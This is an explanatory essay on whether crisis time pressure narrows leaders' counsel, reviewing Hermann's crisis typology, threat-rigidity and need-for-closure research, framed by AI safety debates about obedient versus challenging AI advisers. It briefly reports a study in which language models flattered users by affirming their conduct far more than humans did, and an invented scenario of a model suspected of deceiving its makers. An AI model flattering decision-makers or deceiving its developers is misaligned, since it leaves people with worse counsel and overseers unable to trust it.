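# Crisis time pressure and the narrowing of leaders' circles of counsel

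## What is a crisis, and what does it mean for a leader's counsel to narrow?

Political scientists and psychologists have argued for decades that leaders in a crisis consult fewer people than usual and hear less disagreement from those they do consult. The best-known cases involve presidents and prime ministers in times of international danger, though the claim would also apply to the head of a company or a hospital. A leader's circle of counsel is the group of people whose advice reaches the leader before a decision. Because that circle has begun to include AI systems, the claim now bears on a dispute in AI safety.

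The dispute is over what aim developers should give an advanced AI system. One camp favours obedience, which *beren's essay on obedience and alignment* describes as carrying out human instructions and doing nothing else, without refusing orders or working around them. The other camp wants the system to embody ethical values. A system's principal is the person or body whose instructions it serves.

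One advantage of building an AI to follow instructions, according to Seth Herd's *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, is that its builders keep control of it and can correct it later, so they need not get everything right on the first attempt. Herd would probably choose this approach for the first systems of general human-level ability, but he worries that it makes safety depend on humans, whose instructions may be foolish, malicious or accidentally catastrophic. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) had already pointed out that a system could understand exactly what its principal means and still do damage, because the principal may be misinformed or intend harm. An AI that does whatever its principal orders is therefore only as safe as the principal's judgment, which depends partly on who advises the principal before the order is given.

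One proposed remedy is an AI adviser that challenges the user. Forethought's research note *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) offers draft instructions for such an adviser. If a decision is unusually consequential, the AI should ask whether the user ought to make it quickly, alone and with the information at hand. In one invented scenario, the chief executive of an AI company must respond to a safety team that has seen worrying behaviour in a new model. The team cannot prove that the model deceives its makers but recommends a pause, while two competitors are rumoured to be close behind. The note's ideal response questions the choice between pausing and continuing, suggests a 90-day pause with set criteria as one alternative, and asks whether the executive should be deciding alone. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mostly went straight into detailed analysis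 and rarely questioned the process. The note took a couple of days to produce, and its conclusions are described as very tentative.

This design does not oblige the executive to listen. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) argue that the character of AI systems will matter a great deal. They treat the same problem as part of the main objection to this view, since a user set on grabbing power will typically ignore an AI's pushback or instruct it to act differently. They reply that people often come to an adviser without settled goals, so advice can still influence them. That may well be true on an ordinary day, but if leaders stop listening during crises, they would lose the benefit of a challenging adviser when the stakes were highest.

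The same difficulty remains for a developer that rejects pure obedience. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, observes in its published account of Claude's intended character that people who seize power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate, and it wants Claude to refuse to do so, even when Anthropic asks. In lesser disagreements, it prefers that Claude raise concerns or decline to continue, partly because Claude often lacks context and cannot always check what people tell it. Raising a concern, unlike declining, has an effect only if somebody hears it.

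### Threat, short time and surprise

In everyday speech, people call almost any serious problem a crisis. Charles Hermann complained in *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*, an essay from the late 1960s, that scholars used the word just as loosely. He proposed that a situation is a crisis for a group of decision-makers if it threatens their high-priority goals, leaves them little time to respond, and takes them by surprise.

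Decision time runs until the situation changes so much that the leaders face a different choice. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials' deadline was the moment the Soviet missiles became operational, because they believed that any attempt to remove them after that would risk a launch in retaliation. Surprise depends on what the leaders anticipated, and an analyst can estimate it from how often similar events have happened and whether anyone had drawn up a contingency plan.

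Hermann supposed that decisions go differently when all three features are present than when only one or two are. He treated each feature as a scale and combined the opposite ends of the three scales to get eight types of situation. His examples take the point of view of American policymakers, except for Suez, where the threatened governments were Britain's and France's.

| Type | Threat | Time | Anticipated? | Example | Who takes part |
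|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | High | Short | No | Korea 1950, Cuba 1962 | The most senior officials, who can skip normal procedure |
| Innovative | High | Long | No | Suez 1956 | The ablest people available, with time to search for options |
| Reflexive | High | Short | Yes | Berlin blockade 1948 | Few on the day, working from an earlier plan |
| Deliberative | High | Long | Yes | Berlin 1961 | Many levels and agencies, which bargain hard |
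| Circumstantial | Low | Short | No | Hungarian uprising 1956 | Depends on other circumstances |
| Inertia | Low | Long | No | Khrushchev's fall 1964 | Various offices, often without reaching a decision |
| Administrative | Low | Short | Yes | Loss of a U-2 spy plane 1960 | Middle-level officials |
| Routinized | Low | Long | Yes | Yearly question of communist China's UN seat | Lower and middle-level officials |

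The four rows with high threat matter most here. The 1961 standoff over Berlin was as threatening as most Cold War confrontations. But the Soviet Union had given the Western powers six months to withdraw their forces, Khrushchev had been boasting about his plans for months before that, and American officials disagreed with one another at length. So high threat alone need not narrow a leader's circle of advisers.

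Some of the counsel on the Berlin blockade came before the emergency. When Soviet forces began to stop traffic into the city on 24 June 1948, there was no time for elaborate consultation, and General Clay called for an airlift to start the next day. But he had put the idea to Washington by early April, so an observer who counted only the people consulted on 24 June would have underestimated how much counsel there was.

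The Suez crisis involved threat and surprise but not a shortage of time. Nasser nationalised the canal in July 1956, and the attack on Egypt came on 31 October. That gave the British and French governments time to explore a conference of canal users and a United Nations resolution. If the circle in London was small during those months, time pressure is a poor explanation for it.

Hermann presents his statements about who decides in each type as hypotheses, and he chose the examples himself. He also insists that leaders act on the situation as they perceive it, so what matters is how much time they think they have. Those in charge may have felt more rushed over Korea than over Cuba, by more than the difference in actual time would suggest. Later evidence supports this emphasis on perception. Margaret Hermann and Dayton (2009), in *Transboundary Crises through the Eyes of Policymakers*, examined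 81 cases and found that the urgency and surprise policymakers perceived helped to shape how they went about deciding. That finding concerns the decision process in general, not specifically the size of the circle.

### Three forms of narrowing

Counsel can narrow in three ways, and a leader's diary reveals only the simplest of them, which is that the leader consults fewer people.

A leader may also consult fewer kinds of people. Six advisers from one ministry, trained in the same discipline, make a narrower circle than six drawn from the treasury, the army, the law officers and the opposition.

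The circle may also keep its size and variety while disagreement drops out of it. Sometimes advisers stay silent. Hermann expects a mild version of this in crises, where officials may differ on substance but restrain their antagonisms because they feel they must agree in the end. At other times advisers speak and the leader ignores them. An observer needs private notes or later testimony to identify silence, and the record of what the leader did next to identify ignored advice.

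A leader's circle can narrow in one of these ways while widening in another. A prime minister who expands a committee from six to twelve by adding six allies has consulted more people and will probably hear less dissent. An AI system could have the same effect. TechTarget, a trade publication, reports a 2026 study in *Science* in which 11 leading language models affirmed users' conduct 49% more often than humans did, and participants rated the flattering answers more highly. TechTarget adds that senior executives are especially exposed because their staff already hold back bad news. This is an inference from the executives' position, but it is enough to show why counting an AI as one more adviser can mislead.

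Narrowing is also a change, so identifying it requires knowing whom the leader consulted before the crisis. A leader who always consults the same four people has a narrow circle, but the crisis did not narrow it.

### Five causes, and how to tell them apart

A leader's circle could be small or quiet for at least five reasons. The leader may have too little time. The leader may want secrecy, since each extra person who knows a plan might disclose it. Mental strain may be responsible. Threat-rigidity theory holds that people under threat take in less information and fall back on familiar responses, and psychologists use the term "need for closure" for the wish for any definite answer over continued uncertainty. Some leaders prefer control or loyal company even on calm days. Finally, the leader may rely on an advisory body whose membership was set years earlier with a different emergency in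 mind.

The right remedy depends on why a leader's counsel has narrowed. An adviser that answers in seconds helps a leader who is short of time, but it has no obvious benefit for one who prefers the company of loyal people.

We can separate them by changing one condition, keeping the others as steady as possible, and seeing whether the circle changes. Suppose a minister has 60 minutes before a decision and gives each adviser 10. Hearing six advisers would leave no time to think, and keeping 20 minutes for thought reduces the number to four. In general, if *T* is the time available, *r* the part reserved for thinking and *m* the minutes each adviser needs, the minister can hear at most (*T* − *r*) / *m* advisers one after another.

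Now suppose the same minister has a week, but other business leaves only one hour a day for this problem over five working days. If half of those 300 minutes are reserved for thought, there is still time to hear 15 advisers at ten minutes each. Hearing the same six as before would mean that lack of time had not caused the narrowing, while hearing all 15 would mean that it had. If the minister hears nine, lack of time had excluded three advisers and something else excluded the other six.

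Real crises rarely leave as little time as the hour assumed above. Truman first met his advisers on Korea on a Sunday evening in June 1950 and committed ground troops early that Friday. Kennedy proclaimed the blockade of Cuba a week after his first meeting on the missiles. Hermann gives both as examples of short decision time, but by the arithmetic above, either president could have consulted a fairly large circle, at least if he expected to have as many days as he did.

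The formula assumes that the minister hears advisers one at a time. A leader with a fixed hour can instead hear more people in less depth, by giving twelve advisers around a table five minutes each or by reading written notes, which take even less time. A more serious complication is that a deadline limits how many conversations fit and may also put the leader under strain, which reduces the wish to have them. A longer deadline relieves both problems, so it can't show which one narrowed the circle. Cutting each adviser's time from ten minutes to one, while keeping the hour, makes room for sixty people instead of six. If the minister still hears only six, strain may be the reason, and speeding up the advice will not widen the circle.

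The other causes produce different evidence. If secrecy is the reason, the leader should be willing to hear anyone who already knows the secret, so excluding a fully informed critic is evidence against secrecy. A taste for control or loyalty should also show up in the same leader's quiet weeks, and a successor in the same post might consult quite differently in a similar emergency. For a body with fixed membership, the list of members from the month before the crisis usually settles the question. Strain is the hardest to identify from documents, because much of the evidence lies in how a leader treats a dissenter who is already in the room, and a leader who dislikes dissent would treat that person in much the same way.

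Leaders tend to blame time pressure. In another scenario in Forethought's note, a senior executive at an AI company is about to divide three months' computing power among teams, including one working on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. When the AI adviser asks whether the process matches the stakes, the executive says there is no time for a long one. Yet the meeting had been scheduled for a while, and the executive objects to delay because it would be annoying. The adviser then recommends more computing power for the alignment team. The executive dismisses the team's concerns as science fiction and asks for a way to justify giving it the minimum.

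## Does threat make people and organisations rigid?

Mental strain, one of the five causes of narrowing, has a well-known theory behind it. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton set out threat-rigidity theory in a 1981 article in *Administrative Science Quarterly*, arguing that individuals, groups and organisations react to threat in much the same way, by taking in less information, falling back on familiar responses and concentrating influence in fewer people. If this is right, a threatened leader could consult fewer people even with a month to decide.

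Amabile and Conti (1999), in *Changes in the work environment for creativity*, give the theory's definition of a threat as an external event or circumstance that people expect to harm their vital interests. They apply it to a company that was cutting staff. The definition does not require surprise or a deadline, so the theory covers many situations that Hermann would not have called crises.

### The argument at three levels

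Staw and his co-authors built their argument by reviewing earlier studies and collected no new data. According to Psych Safety's summary, *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, each level rests on a different body of research.

The main evidence for individuals came from stress experiments, mostly from the 1940s and 1950s. A person under threat attends to fewer things and becomes more likely to do whatever they have practised most. A driver who learned on dry roads, for example, may brake hard when the car starts to slide on ice.

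For groups, Staw and colleagues drew on research into cohesion and conformity. When members blame a threat on something outside the group and believe they can overcome it, they draw together, support the existing leader and press one another to agree. They ignore proposals that depart from the emerging view and discount the members who make them. Psych Safety notes that this suggests a different explanation of groupthink, Irving Janis's theory that close-knit groups put agreement ahead of good judgment. Every case on which Janis built his theory involved an external threat, so threat may have set it off. Staw and colleagues also cited an experiment in which making a group more cohesive did not worsen its decisions, though Janis would have expected it to.

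People who cite the theory usually forget the second half of its prediction about groups. If members blame the threat on the group's own failings, or expect to lose, cohesion falls, the leader's position weakens and dissent appears. The theory therefore predicts that a cabinet will unite against a foreign enemy it expects to defeat, but will start to quarrel if it thinks its own policy caused the trouble. The common claim that crises silence dissent is broader than the theory supports.

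For organisations, the evidence came from studies of crisis and retrenchment. According to study notes on the article, *Threat rigidity hypothesis* (2008), when an organisation is threatened, messages overload its communication channels, so managers process fewer of them and rely more on what they already know. Authority moves upward, procedures become more formal, and the organisation concentrates on cutting costs. Political scientists claim that something similar happens in governments, and call it contraction of authority.

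In the threat-rigidity account, rigidity can raise an organisation's chances of survival or of extinction, depending on how its situation is changing. If the change is gradual, a response that worked before may be exactly what is needed, but if it is radical, earlier learning no longer applies and rigidity makes the threat worse.

Later experiments fit this condition. In *Participative or directive leadership behaviors for decision making*, 72 teams managed simulated crises. When the emergency was familiar, teams decided more accurately under directive leadership, in which the leader gives instructions and expects people to follow them. When it was unfamiliar, they did better under participative leadership, which gives members a share in the decision. The experiments were randomised, so the difference is unlikely to reflect better teams choosing one style. But they tested which style works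 better, and a leader under threat may not adopt it.

On this theory, the leaders most at risk are those whose emergency resembles nothing they have practised. Surprise alone does not put a leader in this group, because people can practise for emergencies that come without warning, as hospital staff do for fires.

The article combines studies that use overlapping but different ideas of threat and control, and it acknowledges that this makes its conclusions more speculative than would be ideal. Psych Safety treats the parallel between the three levels as well argued but not yet demonstrated.

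### Small groups in the laboratory

The prediction that control tightens did poorly in one careful test. For *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, Driskell and Salas (1991) recruited 78 male trainees at a US Navy technical school. Each trainee was introduced over closed-circuit television to a partner, who was actually a recording. The partner was either a lieutenant, who outranked the trainee, or a seaman, whom the trainee outranked.

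Trainees looked at 25 slides, each with two checkerboard patterns, and chose the pattern with more white. The researchers had picked slides on which neither answer was clearly right. Each trainee made a first choice, saw his partner's choice, which usually differed, and then made a final choice. To create stress, the researchers told some trainees that only their own final score would count for the team and that a little tear gas would enter the room during the task, though they never released any.

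Both partners gave way more often under stress. The juniors kept their own answer in 41% of disagreements, compared with 57% without stress, and the seniors in 60%, compared with 73%. Tighter control under stress would explain the change in the juniors, but it should have made the seniors more stubborn. Driskell and Salas suggest that people under threat may rely more on others when they cannot check a judgment against the facts, and may also want to share responsibility for the result.

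They acknowledge an important limit. In a pair, the partner is the only other source of information, but the head of a large organisation has many sources and might listen more closely to a few trusted subordinates while shutting everyone else out. The stress was also unusual, because good answers would not have kept the gas away. A flight crew in an emergency can end the danger by performing well, and nobody knows whether such groups respond the same way.

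Earlier experiments had given mixed results. Driskell and Salas cite 1958 work by Hamblin in which group members accepted the leader's suggestions more readily under stress. In Lanzetta's 1955 experiment with four-person groups, stress led members to ask for one another's opinions more often and to compete less for leadership. Torrance found that in military teams under stress, members deferred more to the leader, and leaders felt a stronger need to ask for members' judgments.

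Several of these findings suggest that subordinates defer more under stress, while the evidence that leaders stop listening is weaker and less consistent. A leader who still wants to hear objections may therefore hear fewer, because subordinates don't raise them. In a 1971 study, captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during a simulated landing, and a quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer did not take over. The study shows how strong deference can be, but it had no comparison under calm conditions, so it can't show that stress increased deference.

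Encouraging subordinates to speak may not be enough. Driskell and Salas describe a 1970 study in which Katz gave low-status members assertiveness training before a group task. The trained members took a larger part, but the high-status members thought this behaviour was improper and became very hostile. In one incident, a copilot repeatedly gave his captain flight advisories, and the captain told him to "just look out the damn window". Driskell and Salas conclude that training has to change both sides. To reduce rigidity in emergencies, Plotnick, Turoff and Van Den Eede (2009), in *Reexamining threat rigidity*, also recommend the principles of crew resource management, the airlines' method of training crews to work together.

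*The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams* tested whether influence in a crisis goes to rank or to knowledge, using 40 teams of three, each with a leader, an expert and a member without power. The expert was more likely to be named the team's most influential member when the expert was competent, and the leader was more likely to be named when the expert was incompetent. The teams usually reached the correct choice in discussion, whoever had the most influence. This counts against the idea that people in power automatically dominate a crisis team, but the experiment compared good experts with bad ones, so it does not show whether the crisis itself shifted influence.

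In both experiments, the researchers chose the group members, so neither tested whether a leader under threat would have invited the expert or the seaman at all. Outside the laboratory, counsel often narrows because leaders don't invite such people.

### Managers before and after the 2008 financial crisis

Stoker, Garretsen and Soudis (2019), in *Tightening the leash after a threat*, looked for the effect among working managers. A consulting firm had collected ratings of managers from their subordinates, about five per manager, as part of its training programmes. The ratings, from 1 to 6, covered directive and participative leadership. Stoker and colleagues compared ratings from 2007 and 2009 in a sample of more than 20,000 managers, 980 organisations and 36 countries.

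The average rating for directive leadership rose from 3.15 to 3.24. The managers in the two years were largely different people, so the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as age, sex and education. This left an increase of 0.043 points, about one sixteenth of the standard deviation, a measure of how much managers' scores usually vary. Stoker and colleagues call their effects relatively small. They also stress that ordinary year-to-year changes averaged 0.014, although two such years would add 0.028. From 2010 onwards, the increase was no longer statistically significant.

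Participative leadership barely changed. The estimated drop was less than a hundredth of a point, and the margin of error rules out a drop much larger than three hundredths. Stoker and colleagues take this as support for the theory, because a loosening of control would have raised participation. But it is also evidence against a narrowing of counsel, since subordinates did not report having less say in decisions even though managers gave more instructions. Subordinates can't see everyone their manager consults, however, so managers could have consulted fewer superiors or peers without subordinates noticing.

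A bigger threat should presumably produce a bigger effect, but the evidence for this is weak. Directiveness rose more in manufacturing, which the collapse in trade hit hard, but not in finance, where many institutions failed or nearly did. The researchers suggest that government rescues may have softened the threat there. The increase was no larger in countries with deeper recessions. Among the 114 organisations with data from both years, the manufacturing result disappeared, while the general increase remained and was somewhat stronger.

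One difference remained in that smaller sample. Directiveness rose more in countries with high "power distance", where people more readily accept an unequal distribution of power. The full-sample estimates imply almost no increase in a country one standard deviation below the average for power distance (0.042 minus 0.039). Stoker and colleagues had predicted this difference, reasoning that managers under threat fall back on what is customary, and that giving orders is more customary in some countries than in others.

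This result exposes a conflict between two of the theory's predictions. Suppose a chief executive has spent twenty years calling in critics before every major decision. The 1981 article predicts that threat triggers the best-learned response, so this executive would call them in again. It also predicts that threat concentrates influence among fewer people, so the executive would leave them out. The two predictions agree only when the leader already habitually decides with few people.

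The study also has no comparison group, because the financial crisis affected almost everyone. Its figures would therefore include the effects of anything else that changed managers' behaviour between 2007 and 2009. Rigidity may not always follow threat, either. Muurlink, Wilkinson and colleagues, in *Managerial autism*, studied five young, fast-growing Australian firms around the time of the crisis and suggested that rigid management can itself create stress. Five firms are too few to show how common this is, but they are a reason for caution about assuming that strain caused rigidity when the two appear together.

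### When threat prompts risk-taking

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, predicts nearly the opposite. People tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and to accept it when they stand to lose. Faced with a certain loss of $500 or a coin toss between losing $1,000 and losing nothing, many people choose the coin toss. George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2006), in *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change*, add that the prospect of loss may speed up the search for solutions and draw attention to unfamiliar ones. On that view, a threatened leader would search more widely.

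There is evidence for this view too. Stoker and colleagues acknowledge a 2016 study by Aghion and others, which found that organisations hit harder by the financial crisis decentralised more in response. Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) use research on resilience, the ability to keep adjusting well under difficult conditions, to qualify the claim that threat produces rigidity.

George and colleagues try to reconcile the two theories by separating two kinds of threat. When managers expect to lose resources, such as money, they take risks and try new things. When they feel they are losing control and cannot estimate what will happen, they stick to routine. In one of their examples, a university that might lose funding adopted new budgeting practices. In another, activist organisations adopted conventional structures to keep control while satisfying their many constituents.

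The distinction between threats to control and threats to resources is plausible, but it is hard to apply in advance. In the studies that George and colleagues cite, managers' perceptions of the two correlated at 0.50 to 0.56, so a manager who sees one often sees the other. Stoker and colleagues classify the 2008 crisis as a threat to control because it was unprecedented and unexpected. But it was also an enormous loss of resources, and if managers had become less directive, a defender of both theories could have classified it as a threat to resources instead. Unless researchers measure how managers see a threat before observing their reaction, almost any result will fit the theories.

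Evidence that threat makes organisations bolder also does not show that their leaders hear more advice. A leader can adopt a risky plan without consulting anyone, or consult thirty people and keep last year's policy.

DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than four decades of work on threat rigidity in *Old Habits Die Hard*. They conclude that the theory is popular in many fields, but that researchers have often neglected its assumptions and core arguments and done little to develop it. They ask future researchers to clarify which threats produce rigid responses, establish when the theory holds, and follow rigidity across levels and over time. Until researchers clarify which threats produce rigidity, nobody can say in advance which crises should narrow a leader's counsel.

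### Threat without a deadline

Very little of this evidence concerns time pressure. Driskell and Salas frightened their trainees but did not hurry them. Stoker and colleagues used ratings of how managers generally behaved in 2007 and 2009, and most of those managers' decisions probably had no emergency deadline. The experiments with 72 teams treated speed as an outcome. Directive leadership produced faster decisions when the crisis was familiar, but this does not show how a deadline changes a leader.

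The theory gives some reason to doubt that urgency causes rigidity. George and colleagues observe that opportunities, like threats, feel urgent, yet they read the 1981 argument as implying that opportunities free organisations to leave their routines. If urgency alone made people rigid, opportunities would too. But the long American debate over Berlin in 1961 suggests that threat may still need a short deadline before it narrows a leader's circle of advisers, though this is only one case.

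A shortage of time contributes directly to the overload of an organisation's communication channels. More messages arrive than managers can read before they have to act, so a longer deadline or a faster way of reading them should help. The other two mechanisms, a frightened person's narrowed attention and a group's pressure to agree, do not require a shortage of time.

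## Why do groups facing a deadline reject the member who disagrees?

Research on the need for closure deals with deadlines more directly. In *The Psychology of Closed-Mindedness*, Kruglanski (2004) distinguishes this need, the wish for any definite answer, from the wish for a particular answer. A college admissions officer who looks up an applicant's exam score has a need for closure, because any score will let her get on with the decision. The applicant's mother wants a good score, which Kruglanski calls a need for a specific closure. Leaders also differ in whether they want any answer or a particular one.

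People want closure more strongly when they have more to gain from an answer or more to lose by going without one. A deadline strengthens this need because people must decide before they can act. Noise, fatigue, alcohol and boredom also strengthen it, by making further thought unpleasant. Fear of a serious mistake usually weakens it. The need also varies with temperament, and Kruglanski and his colleague Donna Webster designed a questionnaire to measure how strongly a person generally wants closure.

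Kruglanski and Webster (1996), in *Motivated closing of the mind*, trace the effects to two tendencies. People want to reach an answer as soon as possible, so they seize on an early one. They also want to keep it as long as possible, so they freeze on it and resist new information. A finance minister with no view about a failing bank might accept the first official's proposal within minutes, then dismiss a better one an hour later.

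Kruglanski explains hostility towards a person by drawing on work from around 1950 by Leon Festinger and Stanley Schachter. Festinger argued that people can feel sure of a shared opinion only if the group agrees on it, so one dissenter keeps the question open for everybody. The others can try to persuade the dissenter, change their own minds, or stop counting that person as one of the group.

### The scouts and the desert settlement

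In 1991 Kruglanski and Webster published four experiments on whether groups that want closure turn against a dissenter. In the first, boys and girls from Tel Aviv scout groups had to choose a site for their annual two-week working camp. One option was an established kibbutz with swimming pools, lawns and tennis courts, and the other was a new desert settlement without indoor bathrooms. The scouts were idealistic and overwhelmingly preferred the desert. In each group, the researchers secretly recruited one member of middling popularity to argue either for the desert, like everyone else, or for the kibbutz.

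The recruited scout spoke under one of three conditions. Suppose the discussion was due to last an hour. The scout would speak after ten minutes in the early condition, with fifty left, and after fifty minutes in the late condition, with ten left. In the third condition, the scout would also speak after fifty minutes, but the researchers had postponed the deadline, so fifty minutes still remained. The researchers then measured how far the others' opinion of the scout had shifted.

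Scouts who argued for the majority's choice got much the same reaction whenever they spoke. Dissenters' ratings did not fall significantly when they spoke early, fell most when they spoke late, and fell by an amount in between when they spoke after the postponement. The late and postponed groups heard the dissenter at the same point in the discussion, so the difference between them isolates the effect of the deadline, and rejection was significantly stronger when little time remained. But the postponed groups had as much time left as the early groups and still marked the dissenter down, so something besides the deadline must have contributed. Perhaps the scouts had had longer to settle on an answer, as the idea of freezing suggests.

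Kruglanski's account gives the direction and statistical significance of these shifts but not their size, so it doesn't show whether the late dissenters met hostility or mild irritation. Some irritation may be reasonable. Paul 't Hart observed in his 1994 work on groupthink that every group has to stop deliberating at some point, and that the search for agreement becomes excessive when it starts too early and restricts the discussion too much. A group has little time to examine an objection raised just before a vote, and members may resent its timing more than its content.

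The other three experiments used noise instead of a deadline. The second used University of Maryland students who favoured drug testing for athletes, as most students there did at the time. They had to reach a unanimous decision about a case of compulsory testing. Two planted members joined each discussion, one arguing for the majority's view and one against it, taking turns in the two roles. Students in a noisy room rated the dissenter lower than students in a quiet room did.

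To check whether noise had simply made people irritable, Kruglanski and Webster ran the experiment again, letting some groups decide by majority vote while others had to be unanimous. Irritable students should have disliked the dissenter under either rule, but the students rejected the dissenter only when the room was noisy and the group had to be unanimous. In the last experiment, noise raised the ratings of a member who spoke up for the majority's view, which also counts against irritability as the explanation.

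The effect of the voting rule is relevant to heads of government because a president can usually overrule advisers. On this evidence, a president under pressure has less reason to resent a dissenter than a cabinet that must agree on a common line does. But the majority rule did not give the dissenter more influence. The students could finish without the dissenter's consent, so they could ignore the argument and still like the person. An adviser in that position stays in the circle of counsel, but the leader hears no more disagreement than if the adviser had left.

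The noise experiments also suggest that lack of time is not the only cause of narrowing. Kruglanski treats noise and deadlines as different ways of raising the same need for closure. If he is right, an exhausted leader could turn against dissenters even with a week left to decide.

### How a hurried group talks

*Motivated cognition and group interaction* (De Grada, Kruglanski and colleagues, 1999) reports two studies of groups with no planted dissenter. Students at the University of Rome played the managers of four company departments, who had to divide a cash prize among four deserving employees. Each manager had one candidate to support. In the first study, 24 groups talked for half an hour, and then the researchers put half of them under time pressure. Those groups took another 20 minutes on average to finish, and the rest took another 36.

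Observers classified each person's remarks on the video recordings. Under time pressure, a larger share of the remarks were about the task and a smaller share were friendly or supportive. People who scored high on the need-for-closure questionnaire showed the same pattern even without time pressure. Hostile remarks were rare throughout, and neither time pressure nor personality had a significant effect on them.

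The study's evidence on conformity comes from a second experiment, which did not vary time pressure. It compared five groups of people who scored high on the questionnaire with five groups who scored low. Members of the high-scoring groups reported more pressure to conform, and observers who did not know which groups they were watching agreed. In the high-scoring groups, some members were also much better than others at continuing to speak when someone tried to interrupt. These results come from only ten groups and show how people who like closure behave together.

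A deadline can make a discussion more unequal. Kruglanski describes a 2003 study by Antonio Pierro and others in which groups under time pressure concentrated their conversation among fewer members than other groups did. In another part of the research, observers rated how authoritarian, assertive, dogmatic and egocentric each participant seemed. These ratings correlated more strongly with control of the floor in groups of people with a high need for closure, and fellow members saw those who controlled the floor as influential leaders.

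*Groups as epistemic providers* (2006) attributes pressure for uniform opinions, rejection of dissenters, resistance to change and the encouragement of autocratic leadership to a high need for closure, whether that need comes from members' personalities or from their situation. The paper gathers this work into a single theory and calls the whole pattern group-centrism. On leadership, Kruglanski reasons that a group agrees more easily when only one or a few opinions govern the discussion.

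On this account, autocratic leadership in a crisis can begin with the advisers, who may prefer someone to take over when they are tired or hurried. Driskell and Salas's junior trainees similarly gave way more often when they expected tear gas. But the Roman groups started without a leader, and a dominant member emerged among equals, whereas a prime minister is already in charge and chooses whom to invite.

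### Before and after an opinion forms

Seizing and freezing lead people to treat someone with a new argument in opposite ways. Kruglanski, Webster and Adena Klem tested this in 1993 with two-person mock juries. Each participant read about a civil suit between an airline and a lumber company, recorded a verdict, and then discussed the case with a partner, who worked for the researchers and always took the other side. Half the participants had also read a legal analysis that clearly favoured one party. The rest had little basis for their verdict. During some sessions, a computer printer made a lot of noise.

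When the printer was running, participants who had not read the legal analysis tended to give way more and spent less time arguing, while those who had read it tended to resist more. A second experiment used scores on the need-for-closure questionnaire instead of noise and found the same reversal. In both experiments, people with a high need for closure also reported a stronger wish to agree with their partner, whether or not they had read the analysis. Those with only a hunch could reach agreement by giving in, but those with a firm opinion apparently hoped their partner would give in.

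Shoppers behave similarly. In a 2002 study by Vermeir, Van Kenhove and Hendrickx, people chose repeatedly among brands of detergent and margarine in a simulated shop. Those with a high need for closure looked up more product information before settling on a consistent rule for choosing, such as price, than afterwards. People with a low need for closure showed no such difference.

These results suggest that the timing of an objection can matter as much as its quality. A leader under time pressure may be unusually receptive to an adviser who questions their assumptions on the first morning, but that afternoon the same objection could meet more resistance than it would on a calm day. An official who waits for complete evidence could therefore object too late to make a difference.

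Early influence is also risky, because a person who seizes on an answer doesn't weigh it very carefully. In the 1993 experiment, the legal analysis was simply the material that came first, and it hardened opinions against whatever followed. If a leader reads an AI system's briefing before speaking to anyone, the briefing might have the same effect and make human critics less welcome. A challenging adviser that speaks first would therefore do better to keep several options open than to argue for one.

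Raising an objection early helps only with leaders who would accept any answer. A leader who has wanted a particular outcome for years has a need for specific closure, and will resist an unwelcome argument even on the first morning of a crisis.

### From students to heads of government

The most important difference between ministers and the scouts and students in these studies may be the stakes. Kruglanski's theory implies that high stakes should reduce the effect, since people who fear a serious mistake keep their minds open longer. Webster tested this in 1993, using alcohol to raise the need for closure. Groups of three drank orange juice with a moderate dose of vodka, a low dose or none, and then chose among three candidates for a student office. Each member knew some facts that the others didn't, and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling them. The more the members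 had drunk, the less they mentioned facts that only they knew, and the less often they chose the best candidate.

However, the alcohol made no significant difference in those of Webster's groups that expected to explain their decision to the experimenter on tape. If expecting an interview can cancel the effect, expecting an inquiry or an election might too. But an audience can also increase a leader's desire for closure. Kruglanski notes that people want closure more when those they care about admire it, and voters often admire decisiveness.

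The planted dissenters also had no special standing. They were scouts or students, whereas a minister's critics may include a chief of staff or chief scientist, whose expertise a hurried leader may need. Who the target is could matter in other ways. Doherty found in 1998 that people motivated to reach closure judged a woman who departed from cultural norms more harshly than people motivated to avoid closure did, though she was judged for nonconformity and not for arguing in a meeting. The noise experiments repeated the scouts' result with different people and a different source of pressure, but the same two researchers ran both sets of experiments.

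Some evidence comes from professionals. In a 1998 study, Philip Tetlock examined political experts' forecasts about the Soviet Union, South Africa and Canada after events proved them right or wrong. Experts who combined a high need for closure with a taste for simple explanations were less willing to admit mistakes and preferred to say they had almost been right. Golec and Federico (2003) reanalysed a 1966 survey of American foreign policy officials and found that the more rigid ones supported arms control less, especially if they already saw conflict as a contest. Both studies suggest that experience does not protect people from freezing, but neither observed how an official treats a colleague who disagrees.

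*Intelligence Failure and Need for Cognitive Closure* (Bar-Joseph and Kruglanski, 2003) provides the most direct link to government. It examines the Egyptian and Syrian attack of October 1973, which surprised Israel even though it had detailed intelligence about the preparations. Eli Zeira, the director of military intelligence, thought war very unlikely. According to Kruglanski's book, someone heard him say that officers who had predicted war that spring should not expect promotion. About 20 hours before the attack, he delayed a report that the Soviet Union knew war was coming. Policymakers did not know that his own analysts disagreed with one another.

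Zeira's treatment of dissent fits the theory, but the explanation is partly circular. Kruglanski infers that Zeira had a high need for closure from his authoritarian manner and intolerance of other opinions, then uses that need to explain why he suppressed them. Kruglanski acknowledges that such cases are historical reconstructions and do not rest on controlled measurement. A deadline also does not explain Zeira's threat about promotions, which he appears to have made months before the war and which looks more like a habit. An ISSF roundtable on a book by Uri Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott likewise treats the need for closure as varying from leader to leader.

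The officials who launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, killing everyone on board, were facing a deadline. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had objected to the launch. Kruglanski suggests that the approaching launch made NASA's managers hold more firmly to a decision they had already made. But the managers also badly wanted to launch because of their budget and schedule, so the effect of time pressure can't be separated from the effect of wanting to launch. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, opposed the launch at first. He testified that he changed his position after being told to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. NASA's contract was worth an estimated $400 million a year to Thiokol, which could explain his change of mind even without a deadline.

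## Do governments concentrate decisions at the top in a crisis?

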